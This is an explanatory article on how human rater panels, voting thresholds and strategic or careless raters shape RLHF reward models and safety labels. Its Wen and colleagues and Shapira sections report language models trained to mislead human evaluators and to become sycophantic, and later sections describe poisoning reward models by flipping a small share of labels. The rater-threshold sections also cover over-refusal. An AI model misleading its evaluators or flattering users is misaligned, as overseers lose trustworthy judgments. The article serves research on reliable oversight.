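OpenAI's launch-blocking safety tests had mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. The company now promises to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good and the only evidence against the model is qualitative. It also plans to test for sycophancy before launch. But it doesn't say how many testers must object or who decides, so the weight of a minority objection still depends on the judgement of whoever approves the launch.

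### How training finds shared mistakes

A panel of raters can become less reliable even if none of the raters changes. Training favors outputs that score well, and a bad output scores well when raters miss its flaws. The model therefore produces more of the flaws that nearly every rater misses, because they are rewarded much more than flaws that only one rater in five misses.

Suppose each rater wrongly approves 20% of ordinary bad answers, independently of the others, but 90% of "traps", bad answers with a flaw people tend to overlook. At first, 1% of bad answers are traps. The table shows how a panel of five performs as that share rises.

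| Traps among bad answers | One rater approves | Error correlation | Majority accepts | Unanimity accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21% | 0.03 | 6.7% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 55% | 0.49 | 52% | 30% |
| 100% | 90% | 0 | 99% | 59% |

A developer who measured the correlation before training would find almost none and might conclude that a unanimity rule was safe. But once half of the bad answers are traps, unanimity accepts nearly 50 times as many bad answers as before. A small bias among raters is enough to produce that share of traps. With the same penalty strength of 0.05, traps make up half of the bad answers at the optimum if their reward is 0.23 higher than that of other bad answers, which happens when raters prefer the trap 56% of the time.

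The last row shows why the correlation alone can mislead. When every bad answer is a trap, there is no longer a mix of easier answers and traps to make raters' errors correlate, so the correlation returns to zero even though the panel is nearly useless. How often the whole panel is wrong at once remains a better guide, but the developer has to measure it again on outputs from the newly trained model.

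### Wen and colleagues' experiment

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes errors harder for people to catch. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the questions, they used two reward models in separate runs, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' responses. For the programs, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests, which imitated how people had checked code in a pilot study.

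They then hired 35 people to judge the answers, allowing three minutes per answer, and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs, allowing ten minutes per program. The evaluators could read the passage or run the code, and earned more for correct judgements. They judged outputs for 250 questions in each task without knowing whether each output came from before or after the reinforcement learning.

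Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the outputs were correct. The table shows how often evaluators accepted wrong outputs before and after training. Wen and colleagues measured the rates for individuals, and the panel rates are calculated from those, assuming evaluators err independently.

| Task and reward | One evaluator | Majority of five | Unanimity of five |
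|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 33% → 77% | 1.2% → 12% |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 44% → 84% | 2.2% → 17% |
| Programs | 29.6% → 47.9% | 16% → 46% | 0.2% → 2.5% |

On the questions, a majority does better than a single evaluator before training but worse afterwards, because most evaluators now accept the wrong answers. Unanimity still helps, but it lets through roughly ten times as many wrong outputs as it did before training.

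Shared blind spots would raise the unanimity rates further, and the evaluators seem to have had some. After training, incorrect programs could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, whereas incorrect programs from before training typically failed the first. If people tend to write the same simple tests, a program that passes one evaluator's tests will probably pass the others' too. Most evaluators also made more errors after training (between 71% and 90% of them, depending on the task and reward).

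However, the experiment has serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the reward models for the questions never saw the passage. The language model saw only a shortened version, which in about 86–88% of cases left out information it needed to answer. Neither model could learn much about correctness, so the training could reward little besides persuasion.

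Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, supplying the full passages and using a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original setup. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study, so we don't know whether evaluators would still have accepted more of the remaining errors. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in real products trained on user feedback. But they question how large the effect is when developers use paid raters and a sound training setup.

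The measured error rates are therefore best read as a warning about assigning rewards without a way to check the facts. A developer can remove much of the incentive to mislead by giving the source material to the reward model as well as the raters.

Shapira and colleagues provide more general evidence about when training amplifies a bias. They wrote prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them all with public reward models. On about 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average reward. They then had a language model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more responses made the selected answer more sycophantic on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others.

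Optimisation therefore amplifies whatever tendency the reward already has, and on most of these prompts the reward was higher for truthful responses. Before training, developers could run a simple check by writing both agreeing and correcting responses to a sample of mistaken users and seeing which ones the reward model scores higher.

### Raters who use the same AI assistant

Raters may also make the same mistakes because they ask the same chatbot for help. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers who pay people online for written responses. Of the 100 with experience of such studies, 44 had noticed participants using language models. The paper also cites an estimate that 30–40% of crowdworkers use them to produce text. Raters who only click on the better response have less reason to use a chatbot, but some may still do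 so. Wen and colleagues dismissed trainee evaluators who submitted ChatGPT-style judgements, and disabled copying so that the rest couldn't easily paste code into a chatbot.

If raters did copy an assistant that often, the damage could be severe. The estimated range includes 37.5%, and in the opinion-leader example, a large panel repeats its leader's mistakes when the rate of copying is above that limit.

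Developers sometimes give raters an AI assistant. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) describes an experiment with 410 annotators, who worked in panels of five to label the themes in excerpts from community conversations. Some panels saw labels suggested by GPT-4 and others saw none. The table shows the share of GPT-4's labels that the panel also chose.

| Votes needed for a label | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
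|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The suggestions roughly doubled the overlap under majority rule but roughly quadrupled it under unanimity. A developer who saw only the final votes might take the extra unanimous labels as a sign of quality. The task was subjective, so we can't say the labels were wrong, but they no longer reflected five separate opinions. They also made GPT-4 look better than it was. Its average F1 score for matching the panel's labels, where 1 is a perfect match, rose from 0.47 to 0.79.

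Letting raters use different assistants may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 between older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. Three raters who each copied a different model would count as only about 1.2 independent votes. But Spiro found no clear sign that skilled human forecasters had absorbed these errors after ChatGPT's launch. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it doesn't rule out some influence.

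The form of AI assistance also affects how much raters rely on it. *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), asked people to check the accuracy of 1,918 AI-written sentences. Raters relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing them only search results and quoted evidence led to more appropriate trust, although even this stopped helping as they gained experience.

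Raters in the same study also seem to have made the same mistakes as each other when they had no assistance. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, was right only 80.6% of the time. A majority vote of five raters who were each right 75.1% of the time and made errors independently would be right about 90% of the time. Some of the gap may come from sentences with few ratings and from counting ties as "inaccurate", but much of it probably comes from sentences that were hard for everyone.

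Having people and AI judge cases separately usually gives better results than showing people the AI's advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested a procedure in which a person and an AI judge a case separately and a second person breaks any tie. This two-of-three majority beat AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, but it did worse when the AI was wrong. The second person rejected the AI's mistake only 47% of the time, whereas people who had first reached the right answer themselves kept it 80% of the time when the AI advised otherwise. Working out an answer first may help people resist bad advice.

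*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that the usual quality check, asking another rater whether an existing label looks right, won't remove a bias that raters share. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) prove in *JABER* that a system can become almost certain of a wrong label if it treats each confirmation as independent. For example, if a longer answer wins because all the raters like length, a second and third confirmation may add no evidence that it is better.

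The method considers together whether a label is right and whether a shared bias supports it, then uses both possibilities to choose the next check. It may ask for a new label instead of another confirmation, or send the item to adjudication. When shared bias made repeat checks unreliable, the method reduced expected loss by an average of 4.65% compared with tracking correctness and bias separately. This gain is modest and depends on having a reasonable model of the bias.

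## Strategic raters: can one labeller steer the reward?

Raters who share a bias distort a reward model unintentionally, but others may do it on purpose. Careless raters have no aim, but they can still change verdicts by clicking without reading or by answering the same question differently each time. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's harm label on 18.6% of prompts. Self-interested raters want something for themselves, such as more pay, more influence or a chatbot that suits their taste. Organised raters work together to change the outcome. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) warns that hostile users could tilt a reward model towards particular political entities or demographic groups. Groups can also coordinate their ratings of public notes on social media for similar reasons.

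### When an honest vote is safe

Suppose a rater cares only about which of two responses wins a majority vote. Lying never helps, because the vote matters only when the others split evenly, and an honest vote then makes the preferred response win. The same is true of any k-of-n rule, because an extra approval can only help an item pass. (The jurors in the laboratory experiments were different because they wanted the correct verdict, not a particular one.)

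This safety depends on each vote affecting only one choice. A reward model generalises, so a vote on one pair also changes the scores of answers in other pairs. Suppose three raters each compare a long and a short answer to a medical question, then a long and a short recipe. The reward model can measure length but can't distinguish the two subjects.

| Rater | Medical answer preferred | Recipe preferred |
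|---|---|---|
| Ana | Long | Short |
| Ben | Long | Long |
| Carla | Short | Short |

If the developer settled each question separately, the long medical answer and the short recipe would both win 2–1, as Ana wants. But the reward model learns a single gap between long and short answers from all six votes, which split 3–3. The gap is zero, so a language model that started out giving long and short answers equally often will keep doing so on both subjects.

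Ana cares more about medicine than recipes. If she votes for the long recipe as well, the votes split 4–2 and the gap becomes ln 2, or 0.69. With the penalty strength of 0.05 from the summarisation project, the optimum favours long answers by about a million to one. If a long medical answer is worth three points to Ana and a short recipe one point, her lie raises her average benefit from two points to three. Majority labels don't prevent this, because her lie changes the two labels from one for each length to two for long answers.

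A better reward model would distinguish recipes from medicine, but any model that generalises must treat some pairs as alike, and raters may disagree about which pairs are alike. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) identifies conditions under which pooling votes is still strategyproof, meaning that no rater can gain by lying. The reward model must be able to represent every rater's preferences, which it cannot do in Ana's case. Raters must always choose the response they prefer, and the training questions must have the same mix as the questions users ask. The trained model must also give each response about as often as raters would choose it. Strong optimisation breaks this last condition, as in the 60/40 example.

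Raters have another reason to lie when there are three or more responses to choose from. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes work by Siththaranjan and colleagues showing that pooled training can act like a Borda count, which scores each response by how many others it beats. A rater can then help a favourite by voting against its closest rival, even when the rival is paired with a response the rater thinks is worse.

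### What one dishonest rater can do

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who want the final model to suit them. Each rater labels a fixed set of pairs, and a response's value to that rater is a weighted sum of its features. A dishonest rater answers as though they had different weights. The developer wants to maximise the raters' average benefit.

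In one of their examples, the two features could be detail and warmth. One rater cares only about detail and the other only about warmth. Response A has 0.5 units of each, while response B has 0.75 units of detail and no warmth. If both raters vote honestly, A wins by 1 to 0.75. If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, the two raters' weights for warmth cancel and B wins by 0.75 to 0.5. The first rater's benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the other rater's falls from 0.5 to 0.

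Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single liar among any number of raters can reduce the average benefit from near its maximum to almost zero under one existing method, which adds up the raters' estimated rewards. This worst case requires the liar to be able to claim a very strong preference about something that doesn't matter to anyone else.

Ordinary pooled votes limit that kind of exaggeration, because the most a rater can do is vote "A". Suppose 99% of votes on some feature are evenly split because those raters don't care about it, and one rater casts the other 1%, always on the same side. The reward gap is 0.02, which at a penalty strength of 0.05 changes even odds to about 1.5 to 1. One rater in a hundred can therefore steer the model noticeably where everyone else is indifferent, but has little effect where the others clearly agree.

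Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategyproof method, meaning one where no rater can gain by lying, achieves in the worst case at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit, where k is the number of raters. Their proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, by which any voting rule with at least three possible winners is open to manipulation unless one voter dictates the result. Suppose the dictator on a panel of five gets one unit of benefit from A and slightly less from B, while the other four each get one unit from B and nothing from A. The dictator chooses A, which produces one unit of total benefit instead of nearly five.

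### The median remedy

The theorem has a well-known exception. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (2019) illustrates it with the choice of an office temperature, where each person has an ideal value and likes other values less the further they are from it. Suppose five people want 18, 19, 21, 22 and 24 degrees. The average is 20.8, but the person who wants 24 can raise it to exactly 24 by asking for 40. The median is 21, and asking for 40 doesn't change it.

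Kleine Buening and colleagues apply this idea to reward models. Their method estimates each rater's weights separately and takes the median for each feature. Because the estimates are uncertain, it then chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable weights the data allow.

With perfect estimates, no rater gains by lying. With n labels per rater and d features, the possible gain is at most proportional to √(d/n), so four times as many labels halve the limit. The limit is also higher if a rater's pairs cover too little of what the final model might do. Leaving out constants, logarithms and this coverage factor, the method's shortfall from the best possible average benefit is at most

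$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}+k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

The first term comes from using the median instead of the average, and the second comes from estimating the weights. Adding raters reduces the first but increases the second. If a developer doubles the number of raters, keeping the second term constant takes four times as many labels from each rater, or eight times as many in total.

The guarantee also requires that the model can adjust every feature independently, but an answer can't become much more detailed without also becoming longer. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* describes a similar problem with budgets, where taking the median for each item fails because the shares must add up to a fixed total.

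The first term is also too optimistic when opinions are lopsided. Suppose 70% of raters slightly dislike safety warnings (a weight of −0.1), while 30% badly need them (a weight of 1). The average weight is 0.23, so including warnings gives the greater total benefit, but the method uses the median, which is −0.1, and leaves them out. Adding more raters with the same mix of opinions doesn't help. The proof assumes the median approaches the average as the number of raters grows, which isn't true here. Kleine Buening and colleagues report no experiments, so we don't know how the method performs on real preference data.

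Wojtowicz and colleagues analyze another strategyproof rule, which picks a rater at random for each question and follows that person's choice. A rater can lose but never gain by lying, because their choice counts only when the rule picks them. They prove that a single model can at least approximately reproduce the rule's average result. The rule shares the median's weakness when a minority has a strong need and the majority mildly opposes it. But on four real datasets, including 2,387 people's choices between chatbot responses, the rule lost only a limited part of the best possible benefit.

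### Raters who want influence or pay

Developers often give more weight to raters who seem accurate, which can also encourage raters to lie by overstating their confidence. In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, Hao and Duan (2026) consider raters who report probabilities, such as the chance that a road is congested. In their example, a report within 0.2 of the truth (0 or 1) gets a weight of 1, and one within 0.5 gets half that. A driver who believes the chance is 60% can expect an average weight of 0.3 for reporting 60%, but 0.6 for reporting 80%.

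They also show that weighting raters by their agreement with the majority rewards copying, and that taking the median never gives the most accurate rater extra influence. Their own rule reduces a rater's weight in proportion to the squared error. The driver's expected squared error is 0.24 with an honest report and 0.28 with a report of 80%, so the driver can expect to lose less weight by reporting honestly. The rule works only if the truth is later known, as it is when road sensors measure the traffic, so it doesn't suit matters of taste.

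It also concentrates power. In a simulation with five raters, the most accurate one ended up with over 90% of the total weight. That works if raters only want influence, as Hao and Duan assume. A rater who wants to change the model could gain weight by rating honestly and then lie in a few important ratings.

Other checks work best against carelessness. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) recommends mixing in a few tens to a hundred questions that have clear answers but look like the rest. For questions with no correct answer, *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) suggests asking raters to label some items twice. A rater who lies consistently, or only about one topic, could pass both tests. Paying for accuracy is also difficult because raters can copy a good AI assistant. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) cites a finding by Bastani and Cachon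 that such incentives can become prohibitively expensive as the AI improves.

### How each voting rule responds

Suppose 60% of honest votes favour longer answers, as in the earlier example, but 10% of raters always vote for the shorter answer. The table shows the reward gap in favour of longer answers when these raters are spread randomly across panels of five. The results for the median assume that every honest rater has the same mild preference and labels enough pairs to reveal it.

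| Treatment | Gap, all honest | Gap, 10% dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| All votes pooled | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Majority labels | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| Only pairs with at least 4 of 5 agreeing | 1.35 | 0.53 |
| Only unanimous pairs | 2.03 | 0.80 |
| Median of raters' own gaps | 0.41 | 0.41 |

The first four treatments all lose about 60% of the gap and would start to favour shorter answers once more than a sixth of the raters were dishonest. Filtering for agreement doesn't make it harder for dishonest raters to reverse the preference.

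The median does much better here because most raters report the same weight. If 60% of honest raters always wanted longer answers and 40% always wanted shorter ones, the median would switch direction at the same point as the other rules. The median also treats each account as a separate rater, so someone who poses as several raters is counted several times.

Strict filters are much more vulnerable when a dishonest rater sits on every panel, as could happen with a small team. In the next table, one of the five raters always votes for the worse response, and the other four each choose the better one 80% of the time. The arrows show the change from a panel of five honest raters with the same accuracy.

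| Votes needed to keep a label | Wrong label kept | Right label kept | Pair dropped | Kept labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% → 18% | 94% → 82% | 0% → 0% | 94% → 82% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% → 2.7% | 74% → 41% | 26% → 56% | 99% → 94% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% → 0.16% | 33% → 0% | 67% → 99.8% | 99.9% → 0% |

As with approvals, a stricter filter makes it harder for a strategic rater to insert a wrong label but easier to delete a right one. Under unanimity, the few labels that remain are all wrong, because they come from pairs on which every honest rater made a mistake. A developer who saw only the final dataset would see perfect agreement among the raters.

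Random assignment prevents much of this. If the same dishonest 20% of raters were scattered across many panels, about 95% of the unanimous labels would be right. A developer can also record dropped pairs and check whether one rater's lone objections nearly always fall on the same side.

### Corrupted labels: how many it takes, and defences

The share of corrupted labels needed to do damage depends on whether the corruption is random or targeted. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) found that halving the average reward gap required randomly swapping 16.3% of labels for a model with 86 million parameters and 32.6% for one with 2 billion. Accuracy didn't fall in step with the gap, so a developer who monitors only accuracy could miss the damage.

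Targeted corruption can take far less. *SAFER* (2025) cites studies in which corrupting 0.5% of the preference data was enough in one case and 0.3% of the labels in another. In a dataset of 40,000 pairs with one vote each, 0.3% is 120 votes, which a single rater could cast. But *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof by Nika and colleagues that an attacker who can only add new data may need a large amount of it.

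One defence corrects the training loss for an assumed rate of flipped labels, ε. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for direct preference optimisation, where L(A) is the loss if the recorded winner is right and L(B) the loss if the label should be reversed:

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)L(A)-\varepsilon L(B)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

In effect, the correction changes an observed vote share s to (s − ε)/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the share of votes flipped by random error. If the true share is 60% and errors flip 10% of votes, the developer observes 58%, and the correction restores 60%. At a flip rate of 50%, the labels contain no information and the formula divides by zero.

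The correction assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions, which isn't true of raters with an agenda. When 10% of raters always vote for the shorter answer, the observed share is 54%, and the same correction raises it only to 55%. *CleanRM* (2026) lets error rates differ by direction and by item, and uses a small set of trusted labels to help train the reward model. It is designed for ratings of single responses, such as likes.

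Other defences are designed for deliberate attackers. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* proposes training methods that withstand a limited number of flipped labels, including labels chosen by an adversary. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* uses a simple reward model to test a method for certifying robustness against attackers who adapt during training. For feedback from anonymous users, *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing people responses from two models, one known to be better, and giving more weight to users who prefer the better model's responses. This should filter out careless users, but an organised group could earn a high weight by answering ordinary questions honestly and lie only on the topic it cares about.

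## Labelling AI answers as harmful: majority vote or a single objection

When raters label AI answers as safe or harmful, developers must decide how much a lone objection counts. The objector may be dishonest or careless, but may also be the only rater who noticed a danger. Developers use these labels to teach models what to refuse and as the answer key in safety tests.

### One answer, two labels

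*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a conversation in which a chatbot suggests tea for a cough. Raters with a college degree labelled the reply unsafe, perhaps because it could pass for medical advice, while those with a high-school education or less labelled it safe. If the only graduate on a panel of five objected and the other four raters saw nothing wrong, the reply would be labelled safe by majority vote but unsafe if a single objection were enough.

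A majority vote misses harm that only a few people recognise, such as an insult that only its targets understand. A single-objection rule produces labels that teach a model to over-refuse, withholding harmless help. Refusing can also be dangerous. *Guarding with Judgment* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes someone who asks an AI assistant for the elevator and sends a photo that shows flames and smoke. Following directions to the elevator could kill them, but a flat refusal leaves them in a burning building without help.

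The table shows how often a panel would label an answer harmful, depending on how many people in the pool of possible raters would object to it. It assumes that the developer picks raters at random and that they vote independently.

| Share of the pool who object | Majority of 5 | At least 2 of 5 | Any of 5 | Any of 104 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.01% | 0.4% | 9.6% | 88% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 8.1% | 41% | over 99.9% |
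| 33% | 21% | 53% | 86% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 68% | 91% | 99% | over 99.9% |

If 2% of votes are misclicks, a single-objection rule mislabels about one harmless answer in ten with five raters, and nearly nine in ten with 104. A developer who adopts the rule therefore also has to set a fixed number of raters.

### DICES: 104 opinions on each conversation

Safety datasets usually have three to five raters per conversation, too few to show how widely people differ. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked 123 people in the United States to rate the same 350 conversations, in which other people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. They removed 19 who had rushed or given every conversation the same label, which left 104. A second set of 990 conversations has 60–70 ratings each, from a pool of 173 raters in the United States and India.

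The chatbot is long obsolete, but the disagreement among its 104 raters is still useful. Just over 60% of their verdicts were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure". A developer using a single-objection rule would have to decide whether "unsure" counts as an objection.

DICES also applies a less visible threshold to each rater's own answers. Each rater answered 16 safety questions about a conversation, and a single "yes" made that rater's verdict "unsafe". The questions covered hatred and dangerous advice, but also whether the chatbot had engaged with a controversial topic or promoted a brand. *SimBench* (2025), which reuses the larger set, likewise asks whether a reply is "unsafe overall" for any reason. If a rater answers "yes" by mistake to 1% of the questions, that rater judges 15% of harmless conversations "unsafe". With five such raters and a single-objection rule, 55% of harmless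 conversations are labelled "unsafe".

Experts who write safety guidelines for raters also labelled the 350 conversations. Their label differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of them. The experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe" on 30% of the conversations, and the reverse happened on only 4%. If the experts are right, majority voting missed many unsafe conversations and wrongly flagged few safe ones, so the developer should require fewer objections before labelling a conversation unsafe.

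If the raters stand in for the company, the experts' reading of its policy is the standard and the crowd is too lenient. But the experts are too strict if the raters are there to show what the public considers harmful.

### Three raters and 156 decisions

In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) asked three computer-science students what an AI agent should do in 156 short scenarios, such as when it is about to delete a file permanently. The students could answer that the agent should act, ask for permission, ask for missing information, or refuse. The question is about authority more than harm, but the developer faces the same trade-off between wrong actions and too much caution.

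All three students gave the same answer in 79 scenarios, two agreed in 70, and all three differed in the remaining 7. Much of the disagreement was about what the agent should do instead of acting. On the simpler question of whether it should act at once, the published totals imply that they were unanimous in 103 scenarios. The same totals show how the agent's freedom depends on the threshold:

| The agent may act if | Scenarios |
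|---|---|
| at least one rater would let it | 97 |
| a majority would let it | 69 |
| all three would let it | 44 |

Requiring unanimous approval instead of a majority would stop the agent in 25 of the 69 scenarios where most raters would have let it go ahead.

Majority voting also nearly eliminates the strictest answer. The students chose "refuse" 23 times, but two or more chose it in only one scenario. If a single vote to refuse were enough, the agent would refuse in 21 or 22 scenarios.

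Pochampally then compared ten AI models' answers with the majority's. All ten models matched the majority much more often when the raters were unanimous than when they split two to one, as these four show.

| Model | Match on unanimous scenarios | Match on two-to-one scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.5% | 62.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.2% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.7% | 41.7% |
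| GPT-OSS-20B | 60.8% | 39.1% |

The drop ranges from 18.5 to 31 percentage points, but the models aren't necessarily worse at difficult decisions. A rater picked at random from the three would match the majority in every unanimous scenario but in only two thirds of the two-to-one scenarios, a drop of 33 points. The ranking of the models hardly changes between the two kinds of scenario, so a developer who only wants to compare models can use both. An overall score is harder to interpret because it depends on how many disputed scenarios the test contains.

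The models' answers were no less consistent when people disagreed. The models gave the same answer in all five attempts in 81% of the two-to-one scenarios and 78% of the unanimous ones, so a model's consistency is weak evidence of whether people would accept its decision.

Some developers discard disputed items. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built *BabelSafe*, a safety test in 13 language settings, and kept an item only if at least four of five AI judges gave it the same label. Ten people then judged each item in a sample and agreed with the labels 81.6% of the time on average, so near-unanimity among AI judges evidently doesn't guarantee near-unanimity among people.

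### Who objects, and to what

The make-up of a panel matters only if some people are more likely to object than others. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Whose View of Safety?* with DIVE, a dataset of 1,000 AI-generated images and their prompts. They recruited 637 raters in 30 groups of similar size, each a combination of gender, age group and ethnicity. Images received about 32 ratings on average, which cost roughly $14 per image, so large panels are affordable for a test set, if not for all training data.

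Agreement was low, at 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. This is partly because Rastogi and colleagues favoured images on which raters trained in safety policy had already disagreed, so we should expect more agreement on ordinary images.

Raters scored how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought others would find it. The table shows the probability that a rater from one group gives a higher score than a rater from another, where 0.5 means no difference.

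| Comparison | Own view of harm | Expected view of others |
|---|---|---|
| Women higher than men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Black raters higher than White raters | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Generation Z higher than Generation X | 0.503 | 0.502 |

The gaps are real but small, and they shrink when raters try to judge on behalf of others. If scores follow a bell curve, 0.57 corresponds to a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation. With that shift, if 33% of White raters would call an image harmful, about 42% of Black raters would. A panel of five deciding by majority would then label the image harmful 21% of the time if all its members were White and 36% of the time if all were Black. If a single objection were enough, the figures would be 86% and 94%. In this example, the threshold affects the label far more than the panel's ethnicity does.

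However, averages for broad groups can hide larger differences among smaller ones. Black raters as a whole agreed with one another 12% more than with other raters, but for Black raters from Generation Z the figure was 39%. Groups may also agree about most content but differ strongly over a particular kind.

Oesterling and colleagues looked for such differences in the DICES conversations. For each demographic group, they took the group's majority verdict and trained a simple model to reproduce it with a list of rules. The model labels a conversation unsafe if any of its rules applies. One rule, for example, applies when somebody presents a false claim as true and the chatbot responds kindly and changes the subject. The researchers then compared the groups' rules with one another and with those of a model trained on the majority verdict of all raters.

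In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice, and the chatbot answered warmly and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials considered this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Most groups also had rules that picked out conversations the group considered unsafe but the overall majority had labelled safe. Training only on the overall majority's labels would lose those objections.

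The distinctive rules accounted for fewer of the disagreements from women, White raters, graduates and Generation Z. These are the largest groups in their categories, so the overall majority already resembles them. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the rules of under-represented groups to the majority's model, so that an objection from any group counts.

Labelling an answer harmful when a majority of any one group objects seems fairer than letting any individual block it, but small groups make this rule unreliable. The five racial and ethnic groups in DICES have between 13 and 25 raters each. If each rater independently has a one-in-three chance of objecting to a conversation, at least one group will have a majority against it 24% of the time. A majority of all 104 raters would almost never object.

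Adding rules can also only make the labels stricter. The comparison with the overall majority counts only conversations that a group flagged and the majority passed. It leaves out those that the majority flagged but a group considers acceptable, which could include conversations containing a word that a community uses affectionately about itself. A single-objection rule would make such mistaken flags more common.

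### The case for treating disagreement as error

Raters often contradict themselves, and differences in values between people can't explain this. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* describes a person who scored the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. It also examines ratings from *PluriHarms* (2026), in which 100 people scored the harmfulness of requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. When two requests asked for the same thing in different words, 29% of raters' paired scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version.

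A majority vote handles random slips better than a single objection does, because the other raters usually outvote them. But it can't remove errors that lean in one direction, as they seem to in this data. The researchers (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues) measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, compared with a random selection of that person's scores. The more consistent half of the raters scored harm 13 points higher on average. On simulated panels of five, with a score of 50 as the cut-off for harm, 17 requests changed their majority label when only consistent raters served, and 11 changed when only inconsistent raters did. The paper's headline figure, that filtering reverses 18.6% of majority harm labels, is consistent with this, but the paper doesn't explain how it follows from these counts.

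On this view, developers should remove inconsistent raters' votes before they argue about thresholds. But the measure may confuse inconsistency with a more permissive standard. Someone who objects only to the most explicit requests about self-harm will give high scores to some and low scores to others, and so look inconsistent, while someone who considers the whole subject off limits will look consistent. Removing the first person would remove one side of a dispute, which could explain part of the 13-point gap. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering improves the reward models trained on the labels.

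### The case for a difference in values

In *PluriHarms*, predictions tailored to individual raters were considerably more accurate than predictions based on a consensus, which wouldn't be the case if disagreement were only random error. Ghafouri and colleagues used the same data, so it contains both unstable judgements and stable differences between people.

Adding raters doesn't resolve a stable disagreement. If 60% of people consider an answer acceptable and 40% consider it harmful, a panel of a thousand will measure the split more precisely than a panel of five, but it won't show that the 40% are wrong. The threshold then determines whose view prevails. Majority rule favours the 60%, while a single-objection rule favours the most cautious person who happens to be on the panel. The votes don't establish which rule to use, so the developer has to defend the choice as a fair way to decide.

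A rater's predictable judgments don't always reflect their values, though. Oesterling and colleagues found that some raters marked conversations unsafe because the user had said something harmful, although they were supposed to judge only the chatbot's reply. These raters made the same mistake repeatedly, so a consistency check would miss it. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing. That could reflect a difference in values, but the instructions were unclear about whether changing the subject was acceptable.

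### Finding out which it is

Developers can estimate how much disagreement is stable by showing raters some items twice. For safe-or-harmful votes, the calculation is

$$\text{stable share}=1-\frac{\text{how often raters contradict themselves}}{\text{how often they contradict one another}}$$

If two raters disagree on 40% of answers, but a rater who sees an answer again changes their vote 10% of the time, three quarters of the disagreement is stable. This estimate will be too high if raters remember and repeat their first vote. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest putting at least 20 other items between the two showings, and calculate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget.

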